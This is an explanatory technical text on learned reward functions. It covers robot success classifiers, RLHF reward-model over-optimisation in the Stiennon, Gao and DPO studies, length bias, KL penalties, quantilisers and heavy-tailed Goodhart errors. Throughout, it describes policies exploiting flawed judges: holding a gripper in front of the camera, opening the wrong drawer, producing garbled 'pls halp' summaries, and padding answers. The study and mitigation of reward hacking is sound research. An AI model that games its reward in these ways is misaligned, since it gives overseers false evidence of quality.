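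Żołna and colleagues confirmed this with 25 new human demonstrations. The discriminator gave scores close to 1 to the demonstrations it had trained on but below 0.5 to the new ones, meaning it classified the new ones as the agent's work. The policy did much better when the researchers started the agent's training episodes with the blocks in positions copied from the demonstrations.

Their remedy uses the first ten frames of each episode. The arm has not yet done anything useful in these frames, so any difference between the expert's and the agent's must be irrelevant to the task. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, training pushes it in the opposite direction on them, so that it unlearns whatever it was using to tell them apart. This change raised the score on the cluttered table to about 180. The method also worked when the gripper was a different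 colour in the demonstrations.

With the opening frames but without random changes to the brightness, colour and cropping of the images, the score on the cluttered table was only about 10. Opening frames also cannot reveal a difference that appears halfway through an episode, such as a change in lighting. Żołna and colleagues accept that other tasks may need other sets of frames, which someone would have to choose.

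Another approach is to remove the irrelevant parts of the image before the discriminator receives it. *SeMAIL* (2023) trained an expert and an agent against different video backgrounds. An ordinary discriminator gave the agent scores close to zero, while one that used only information about the robot's body gave scores close to 0.5, which the agent could learn from. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) still describes rewards learned from video that respond to visual distractors instead of the task.

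### Classifiers trained on pictures of the finished task

Photographing a finished task is often easier than demonstrating it. A success classifier learns from photographs of finished tasks and of failures to estimate the probability that an image shows success. The policy's reward is usually the logarithm of that probability.

When the classifier misses a real success, the policy learns more slowly, but when it gives a high score to a failure, the policy learns to repeat that failure. Suppose the classifier's score rises slightly when the gripper hides part of a coaster, because the success pictures show a mug in the same place. Reinforcement learning makes that position more common, and further exploration finds positions that score higher. The arm can end up holding its gripper in front of the camera, a view that appeared in neither the success pictures nor the failure pictures. *End-to-End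 Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) points out that only a set of failures covering every state the robot might reach would rule this out in advance.

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, take the missing failure examples from the policy itself. Their method, VICE, repeatedly runs the current policy, labels all the states it visits as negatives, retrains the classifier and updates the policy. A state wrongly classified as a success therefore loses its high score soon after the policy begins to exploit it.

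Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose negatives came from random behaviour. In one task, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal three metres away, and the classifier had 500 examples of success. The robot ended an average of 2.71 metres from the goal with the fixed classifier and 0.64 metres with VICE. In another task, an arm pushed an object towards a target, and the classifier had 10,000 examples of success. The average final distance was 0.25 with the fixed classifier and 0.09 with VICE. On both tasks VICE also did better than training on the true success signal, which gave no reward until the robot reached the goal, whereas the classifier's score could rise as the robot approached.

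The disadvantage appears when the policy starts to succeed, because VICE labels its successes as failures too. Suppose the two training sets carry equal weight and the policy's successes look just like the user's pictures. If a fraction f of the policy's states are successes, the optimal-discriminator formula gives

D(success) = 1 / (1 + f)

An ideal classifier gives a success a score of 1 when the policy never succeeds, 0.8 when a quarter of the policy's states are successes and 0.5 when all of them are. It would still score successes above failures. A real classifier, trained on a limited number of success pictures, may start to tell the user's pictures from the policy's by lighting or background, like the discriminator that memorised the blocks.

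*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018) proposes leaving the policy's highest-scoring states out of the classifier's negative examples, since many of those states are probably successes. But false positives also score highly, so this can discard the examples that would have corrected the classifier.

Singh and colleagues instead used a program that, at fixed intervals, showed the user the highest-scoring image since the last question and asked whether it showed success. They tested this on a real robot arm with 80 pictures of success per task and between 25 and 75 questions. Training took from 90 minutes to about four hours. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

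| Task | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Ten trials give only a rough estimate of each rate, but the combined method succeeded on all three tasks, while the fixed classifier failed on all of them. When the user confirmed a success, the combined method added it to the positive examples, which partly made up for the successes that VICE had labelled as failures.

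A classifier can also become too accurate to be useful. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) notes that recognising a goal state is easier than reaching one, especially early in training. The classifier may then give almost every state the policy reaches the same very low score, which gives the policy little guidance. Singh and colleagues made the scores change more gradually by training the classifier on blends of two images, with the labels blended to match.

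### Frozen classifiers and near-misses

*SERL* (2024), a software suite for training real robots, describes both approaches, VICE and classifiers trained on hand-picked examples. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) used the second approach for precise assembly work, such as inserting a memory module into a computer's mainboard. They trained a separate classifier for each of four tasks and froze it before reinforcement learning began.

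An operator collected the examples by steering the arm through short runs and holding down a button whenever the image showed success. This produced about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives per task. The negatives deliberately included cases that looked almost like success, such as a part inserted incompletely or unevenly, or a memory module touching the wrong slot. The policy received a reward of 1 when the classifier's output exceeded 0.85 and 0 otherwise. The trained policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of trials.

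These tasks suit a frozen classifier. The arm already held the part, started within about two centimetres of a standard position and had at most 200 steps per episode, so one person could plausibly collect most of the failures that mattered. The operator also gave 20 demonstrations and took over during training whenever the policy went wrong, which kept the policy away from unusual states. Johannsmeier and Narang were testing controllers and ways of guiding the arm, so their results do not show how much the near-misses contributed.

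A classifier's overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. *GroundedDream* (2026) trains policies inside a learned simulation and rewards them using a success classifier. On recorded runs from a conventional simulator, the classifier judged 468 of 500 correctly. It missed 8 of the 276 successes but passed 24 of the 224 failures, about 11%. Only 15 runs were available for testing on each real-robot task, so even a perfect result would be compatible with an error rate of up to 18%. *GroundedDream* takes its final success rates from the conventional simulator's own signal or from real trials, so the classifier's errors can harm the policy but cannot inflate the reported result.

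General-purpose reward models, which score any task from images and a written instruction, cannot rely on a list of near-misses prepared for each scene. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated arm the instruction to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained it with rewards from frozen models. Before this training, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of runs and opened only the upper drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the changes from these rates in percentage points.

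| Reward used in training | Requested drawer opened | Wrong drawer only |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on corrected images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Here the gold score rose with the proxy score, so the usual test for over-optimisation would not have detected a problem. Robometer had also passed an accuracy check. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-drawer run, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Most failures in the check were easily recognised runs in which the arm made little progress.

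Luo and colleagues explain that training can spread the wrong-drawer error even if the reward model does not score the wrong drawer higher than the right one. Training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer scored far higher than doing almost nothing, so training turned some idle runs into successes and others into wrong-drawer failures. The researchers used this rule to predict which of three arrangements in a block-stacking task would go wrong. The share of runs that stacked the wrong block rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two.

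Ending an episode when the reward model detects success does not solve the problem. On the drawer task, 89% of wrong-drawer failures triggered Robometer's success detector, but only 73% of real successes did. Training with this rule and a penalty for each step increased wrong-drawer failures by 11.1 points.

The correction in the last row of the table needs no human labels. After each run, the simulator redraws the images with every object the instruction doesn't name back in its original position, and Robometer scores the new images. The wrong drawer then looks as it did at the start of the run, so opening it no longer raises the score. Luo and colleagues also tested the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training. The arm opened only the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before reward training, 24.2% after training with the ordinary Robometer score and 10.8% after training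 with the corrected one.

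## How true quality rises and then falls under a reward model trained on human comparisons

Only readers can judge whether a summary is good, whereas a simulator can check whether a robot arm opened the right drawer. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI paid people to compare thousands of summaries, trained a reward model on their choices and optimised a language model against it. People who then judged the results found that the summaries improved with optimisation up to a point, then became much worse.

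### Summaries compared by hired readers

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary. They first trained language models to imitate these summaries. Hired labellers then read a post with two candidate summaries and picked the better one, producing 64,832 comparisons. On a subset that the researchers also labelled, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

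The reward model was a copy of the imitation-trained model with an extra output that gave each summary a single score, fitted to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. The policy then learned by reinforcement learning, with this reward:

reward = score − λ · log(π(summary) / π₀(summary))

Here π is the probability that the policy gives the summary, and π₀ is the probability under the model it started from. The log ratio averaged over the policy's own summaries is the KL divergence, so λ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

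Moderate optimisation worked well. Labellers preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to those Reddit users had written for their own posts in 61% of comparisons. They preferred the summaries of an imitation-trained model ten times the size in only 43%.

To find out how far optimisation could go, Stiennon and colleagues took an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, trained on about 47,000 of the comparisons, and optimised several policies against it with different values of λ. Small movements from the starting model improved the summaries. As the policies moved further, the labellers' approval fell while the reward model's predictions of it kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

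The worst examples came from a policy about 250 nats from the starting model. One Reddit author wrote that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and an employee watching Netflix used much the same misspelt phrases and ended with "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still gave the gist of each post.

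A test of the final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model suggests a possible source of the pleas for help. The researchers took summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters are not seeking advice, and added the question "What should I do?" The reward model scored the version with the question higher about two-thirds of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter reward model made this mistake only about a quarter of the time.

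The researchers' best summariser stopped at 14 nats. They had also trained its reward model on more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries by policies optimised against the earlier reward model, which gave it examples of what optimisation produces. Even the earlier reward model was a better target than ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts words shared with a reference summary. When the researchers used best-of-n to optimise for ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

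### A large model in place of the readers

Tracing such a curve accurately takes many human judgements. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, itself trained on human comparisons, in place of people. They used its score, called the gold score, to label 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the remaining pairs to serve as proxies. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and measured the gold score along the way. Researchers later reused this design for judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score.

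Gao and colleagues summarised the results in two formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let R be the average gold score, set to zero for that policy. Then

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α determines the early gains, and β determines how strongly losses build up as the policy moves away. Each method has its own α and β, which can depend on the proxy's size and training data.

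The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers.

| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.36 | 0.90 |
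| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these made-up coefficients, picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers gives 90% of the possible gain in true quality. The later decline is slow, and the whole gain would disappear only when picking from about 24 million answers.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is α − β − β log d, so the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score reaches its peak of 1.36 at 7.4 nats and returns to zero at about 55 nats, which a training run can easily reach.

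Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several forms on their data, so the formulas needed a test on new results. They chose the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the gold score for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right at very small distances, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

Gao and colleagues also use the coefficients to suggest why quality falls. The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, with a slope larger than α. They attribute the difference between that slope and α to regressional Goodhart, or selection for noise, and β mostly to extremal Goodhart. The formulas fit the data whether or not this interpretation is correct.

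### Larger judges and more comparisons

Larger proxies withstood more optimisation. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for every size, while β fell as the proxy grew. A small fall in β moves the peak considerably because β appears inside an exponential. In the example above, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raise its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

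More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, although the coefficients did not follow as regular a pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The loss, which is the average of −log of the probability that the proxy gave to the correct choice, is 0.693 for a proxy that always answers 50–50. Training on 2,000 comparisons lowered it only to 0.686. Going over the same 2,000 four times lowered it only slightly further, to 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. An editor with 25 comparisons among 50 stories would be far below the threshold of 2,000.

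A policy with 6 billion parameters started from better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for both. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. They tried only two sizes, so a larger difference in size could still matter.

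Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when compared by proxy score instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reached a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning stopped its progress earlier and did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence.

The reinforcement learning formula also gives an estimate of what fresh labels could achieve. Suppose developers divide a journey of length d into k equal stages and train a new reward model on new comparisons before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

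R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra term, βd log k, grows with every added stage. This growth cannot continue forever, because otherwise dividing the optimisation into enough stages would give unlimited quality. At some point the stages would become too short for the formula to apply. Gao and colleagues left open how short that is and how well the two assumptions hold in practice.

### What the gold score leaves out

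The gold score in this experiment is also the output of a learned judge. Gao and colleagues print the answers with the highest proxy scores from increasingly large samples for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, and its proxy score was much higher than the sponge's, but its gold score was −0.34. The best of 30,000 explained potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, which is higher than the score for the correct answer, a sponge.

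One riddle is weak evidence about averages over many prompts, but it shows a kind of error that the design cannot measure. The proxies and the gold model share an architecture, and the proxies learned from the gold model's labels, so they can share its mistakes. A policy that exploits a shared mistake appears to improve. Gao and colleagues also point out that human labellers sometimes choose an answer that only seems to be what they want, and the experiment leaves out that source of failure.

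Stiennon and colleagues found the rise and fall with human readers too, so it is not just a product of using models as judges. Their experiment doesn't show that the coefficients would change in the same way with size and data if people gave the gold scores.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

Developers can also train a policy directly on human comparisons. The best policy under a KL penalty has a known form, in which π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ), where r(y) is the reward for response y. Solving for the reward gives

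r(y) = λ · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant

The constant is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it cancels when two of them are compared. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy to fit the human choices. The policy acts as its own reward model, so developers don't need a separate judge or reinforcement learning.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that quality still rises and then falls when models are trained on the Reddit summaries with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which penalise errors differently. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of λ, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. With a low λ, which lets the policy move far from its starting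 point, the policies often did best after a quarter of the training data and then declined. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted GPT-4's verdicts surprisingly well, with half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence. A parabola in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as Gao's formula. Gao and colleagues had used that form for best-of-n. The data therefore confirm that quality rises and then falls, but they don't determine the exact shape of the curve.

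No optimiser had searched for flaws in a fixed judge, so the decline needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses to a prompt, A, B and C. The training data contain two comparisons between A and B, and readers chose A in one and B in the other. DPO fits these choices best when it treats A and B equally. A policy that gives each of them half the time does this, but so does a policy that always gives C, which nobody has read. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible texts, so they leave many such gaps.

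In a small simulation with one comparison between two sequences of actions, all three methods made both sequences less probable and gave substantial probability to some that were not in the data. In the language models trained with DPO and SLiC, how often the policy's implied reward matched the recorded choices was almost unrelated to the quality of its summaries, so testing the policy as a judge would not have revealed the problem.

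### Retraining on the old comparisons

A judge with limited capacity can only approximate true quality, and the best approximation depends on which examples it learns from. Suppose summaries improve with length up to 100 words and then get worse, but the judge can only learn a straight-line relationship between length and score. If nearly all its examples are shorter than 100 words, the best line slopes upwards, however many examples there are. Once a policy has learned to write 150-word summaries, the best line for those summaries slopes downwards.

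Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe over-optimisation as this kind of distribution shift. They proved that the usual procedure can miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and unlimited training. Their remedy is to pause reinforcement learning and retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. The weight of a pair is

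w = (π(a) · π(b)) / (π₀(a) · π₀(b))

where a and b are the two responses. If each has become twice as probable since training began, the pair counts four times as much. In the straight-line example, the few long summaries among the old comparisons would gain influence. The method needs no new labels, but it can only emphasise comparisons that somebody has already made.

Ackermann and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, ordinary reinforcement learning produced summaries that beat the reference in 62.9% of comparisons, averaged over three runs. Two rounds of retraining raised this to 73.6%. With a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, the win rate rose from 64.9% to 79.8% in a single run. The improvement was smaller on a chatbot task.

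The reweighting may explain only part of this. After each round, Ackermann and colleagues also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further from where it started. In a separate single-run comparison, ordinary training scored 59.6%, moving the reference point alone gave 67.5%, and the full method gave 71.7%. The reweighting was also very mild. Raw weights vary so widely that a few pairs can dominate training, so they raised the weights to the power 0.001. A pair that has become a million times more probable then counts at most about 1.4% more than a pair whose probability is unchanged.

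### How much a set of comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit from a simplified model in which gold scores follow a bell curve. Whatever method the developers use, the expected improvement over the starting policy satisfies

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

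Here σ is the spread of gold scores, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of responses that are possible answers to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and provide no information about any others. Developers can hope for at most the best of those 2pM, and the expected maximum of many draws from a bell curve grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

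If p were 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise this ceiling by about 38%. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving the policy further cannot raise the ceiling, which suggests that the divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

To test how the results depend on the number of training comparisons, M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For a proxy with 0.6 billion parameters, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this score, against 80.3% for one in √M and 57.1% for a straight line. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, too close to √(log M) to tell which was better, but √(log M) fitted the results for larger proxies better.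 The smallest datasets were well below the 2,000 comparisons at which Gao's proxies started to learn, so that threshold may not apply to newer models.

The experiments selected and reweighted responses from a fixed pool, without training a policy, and no people took part. The theory also explains a levelling-off more readily than a fall. It assumes that the proxy score is the best possible estimate given the comparisons. The score is then correct on average for the selected responses, so extra optimisation doesn't improve quality but doesn't reduce it either. For quality to fall, the proxy must have errors that optimisation can exploit.

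### Length as a learned shortcut

The most familiar of these errors is length bias, a reward model's tendency to score longer answers higher whether or not they are better. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) traces it to the human comparisons, since annotators may unconsciously assume that longer answers are more thorough. Their preference for length can be slight. When Stiennon's labellers compared two Reddit summaries by the same model, they chose the longer one 54% to 57% of the time.

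The reward model trained by Stiennon and colleagues was more biased towards longer summaries than people were. The researchers asked people to improve existing summaries, then checked whether others preferred the new versions. When the improved summary was shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 63% or 66% of the time (the paper gives both figures). When the improved summary was longer, the figure was about 89% for both people and the reward model.

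A policy can easily exploit length, because adding words is easier than adding insight. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in training came from length alone. They sorted answers into groups that differed by no more than 20 tokens (words or word fragments) and compared scores within each group before and after reinforcement learning, so that longer answers could not explain any improvement within a group. They also repeated the training with the learned judge replaced by a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. The win rates in the table are against the starting model, as judged by a panel of language models.

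| Training comparisons | Average tokens before and after | Share of reward gain due to length | Win rate with learned judge | Win rate with length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT: long answers to questions, compared by people | 100 → 230 | 98% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange: technical answers, ranked by votes | 203 → 257 | 47% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD: dialogue, with machine-made preferences | 59 → 94 | 73% | 63% | 64% |

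The 98% estimate is uncertain because few WebGPT answers had similar lengths before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which left more overlap in length, the share was still 85%.

The panel's preference for long answers only partly explains why the length reward did so well. Picking the longest of eight WebGPT answers produced longer answers than training on the length reward, but they won only 48% of comparisons. Removing the KL penalty also lowered the length reward's win rate from 56% to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so a policy that has to write more learns to write more descriptively. Extra length can make answers better, so it is hard to remove a judge's preference for length without losing something useful.

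Researchers tried to remove the bias towards long answers by penalising length, leaving long answers out of training and strengthening the KL penalty. Some runs failed to learn, and in all the successful ones the answers still grew longer than the starting model's. On WebGPT, the correlation between the reward model's score and answer length was 0.72. Balancing the training comparisons by length removed the correlation, but the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Another change to its training halved the correlation without reducing accuracy.

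Later remedies are more selective. *Beyond Reward Hacking* adds a training term intended to make the reward depend on causes of quality instead of features that only accompany it. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a small model to learn how unearned reward varies with length, because the effect of an extra word is not constant, and a simple penalty treats it as if it were. Training without a separate reward model, as DPO does, does not avoid the problem. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO, quality still rose and then fell. They also found that smaller models relied more heavily on length.

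Some recent reward models favour concise answers over verbose ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested judges on school mathematics problems where the correct answer was sometimes concise and sometimes verbose. An older judge built on the language model DeBERTa chose the correct answer 84% of the time when it was verbose and 50% when it was concise. A newer judge from the research institute AllenAI chose it 56% of the time when it was verbose and 81% when it was concise. A policy optimised against the newer judge might learn to leave out useful explanation.

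Tests of reward models can contain the same shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench2, a widely used set of preferred and rejected answers, for superficial features that distinguish the two. In one of the benchmark's six parts, nine of the ten strongest features concerned properties such as length and formatting rather than particular words. A judge could score well on that part by learning those features. Wang and colleagues report that the preference for long answers persists across training methods and affects judges that score each step of a model's reasoning. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that fixing a single bias redirects the optimisation pressure, so correcting for length alone may shift the problem to another bias.

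## KL penalties and quantilisers as limits on how far the generator may move

Correcting a judge's biases one at a time only works for the biases developers find. Another approach leaves the judge unchanged and keeps the generator close to ordinary human work, where the judge is most reliable. Language-model developers usually do this with a KL penalty. A less common proposal, the quantiliser, picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of what people would produce.

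### The penalised objective and its solution

With a KL penalty, the generator is a policy π that training adjusts to maximise

J(π) = (average of r(y) over outputs y drawn from π) − λ · KL(π‖π₀)

As before, π₀ is the starting model, r(y) is the judge's score and λ sets the size of the penalty. The best policy has the form used in DPO:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove that no policy does better, solve for the score, which gives r(y) = λ · log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ · log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

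J(π) = λ · log Z − λ · KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the maximum is at π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same proof for AI agents that act over many steps.

Suppose π₀ is equally likely to write two stories and the judge scores one of them 2 points higher. With λ = 1, the higher-scoring story becomes about 7 times as likely as the other, and with λ = 0.5 it becomes about 55 times as likely. A story that π₀ would never write keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score.

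Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the solution as a Bayesian update. The starting model is the prior, exp(r/λ) is the evidence and π* is the updated distribution. A large λ weakens the evidence and keeps the update modest, while a very small λ amounts to treating the judge's scores as close to certain.

This reading explains why the penalty preserves variety. Without the penalty, the best policy writes only the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the judge were perfect, and that researchers have seen such collapse in translation, summarisation and story generation. But Bayes' rule gives a bad answer when the evidence is wrong. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account gives little help in choosing λ. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Drifting Preference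 Optimization for One-Step Generative Models*, still describe π* as the common target of preference training.

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it only widened the gap between them. The higher proxy score was expected, since π* has the highest possible proxy score for its KL divergence.

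Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their reinforcement learning algorithm also had a built-in limit on how far each update could move from the previous policy. That limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and they do not know why. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence.

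### Sampling from the top of a human distribution

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, describes it as a compromise between a human and a program that maximises its score. It starts from a base distribution D, such as the stories that human writers would produce, each weighted by how likely it is. The quantiliser ranks these stories by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q and draws one at random. A kept story therefore has probability

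Q(y) = D(y)/q

and every other story has probability zero. If stories with the same score straddle the cut-off, they share whatever probability is left. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides it among them in proportion to D. In every case Q(y) is at most D(y)/q.

Now let c(y) be any cost that is never negative. Its average under the quantiliser is

Σ Q(y) · c(y) ≤ Σ (D(y)/q) · c(y) = (average cost under D) / q

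Sampling from the top 10% can therefore multiply the average harm by at most 10. The proof requires only that the harm is never negative, so the bound covers harms nobody has thought of. *Embedded Agency* compares this kind of sampling to choosing at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher average proxy score. In the worst case, the only costly output is the one whose probability has grown by the largest factor. To keep the average cost within 1/q times its human value whatever the costs are, a strategy must therefore keep every output's probability within 1/q times its human value. The best strategy under that limit gives the top-scoring outputs as much probability as the limit allows, which is what a quantiliser does.

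Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, which weakens as n grows. The winning draft can be harmful only if at least one of the n drafts is, so choosing the best of 16 makes a harmful output at most 16 times as likely as it would be with a single draft.

### A rare harm under each limit

Suppose one human story in 10,000 is harmful, perhaps because it reveals a real person's home address, and the judge gives these stories its highest scores. All of them are then in the top 1%, so a quantiliser with q = 0.01 writes a harmful story one time in 100. Each story it can write is 100 times as likely as under the human distribution, so the quantiliser's KL divergence from that distribution is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

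A KL limit of 4.6 nats allows much more harm. If a policy writes harmful stories with probability h and otherwise writes as people do, its divergence is

KL = h · log(h/0.0001) + (1 − h) · log((1 − h)/0.9999)

The KL divergence reaches 4.6 nats at h = 0.57, so a policy within that limit can be harmful 57% of the time. Training could produce this policy, because it is the π* of the penalised objective when the judge scores the harmful stories 9.5λ above the others and scores all the others equally.

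KL is so permissive because it counts only the logarithm of each increase. Making the harmful stories about 5,700 times as likely adds less than 9 nats to the KL per harmful story, whereas the quantiliser limits the increase itself to 100 times. The difference grows as harms become rarer. If one human story in a million is harmful, the quantiliser permits a harmful rate of at most one in 10,000, but the KL limit still permits 38%.

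This protection lowers the quantiliser's proxy score. If human scores follow a bell curve, the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, while the best policy with the same KL divergence (4.6 nats) averages 3.03. The difference is small, but language-model training often moves much further than 4.6 nats. The best summariser that Stiennon and colleagues trained had moved 14 nats, which corresponds to sampling from the top 1 in 1.2 million of the base distribution. At that distance, the guarantee no longer limits any harm that occurs in more than one in 1.2 million samples from the base distribution.

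### Heavy-tailed errors

Under some conditions, a KL penalty can fail even when the policy barely moves. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than every exponential curve as x grows, as it does for power laws. The paper proves that if the starting model's proxy scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target score and any KL limit, some policy has an average proxy score above the target and a KL divergence from the starting model below the limit.

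The policy in the proof very rarely produces extremely high-scoring outputs. Suppose a story scores above t with probability 1/t³, for any t of at least 1. Stories that score above t then average 1.5t.

| Threshold t | How often the policy writes a story above t | Rise in average score | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 15 | 0.0003 |

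If true quality is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change its average. The policy can therefore have an enormous proxy score and be no better than the starting model. The theorem applies to language models because each step only adds a token to the text and the score depends only on the finished text. It does not require the errors to be independent of quality. The formula for π* cannot be used here because Z, the average of exp(r/λ) under the starting model, is infinite for heavy-tailed scores.

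Defenders of the penalty can reply that it works when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. The factor exp(r/λ) then splits into a quality part and an error part, so the penalised optimum gives good work the same weight as it would with a perfect judge. Kwa and colleagues proved that under these conditions, if quality has no upper limit, true quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

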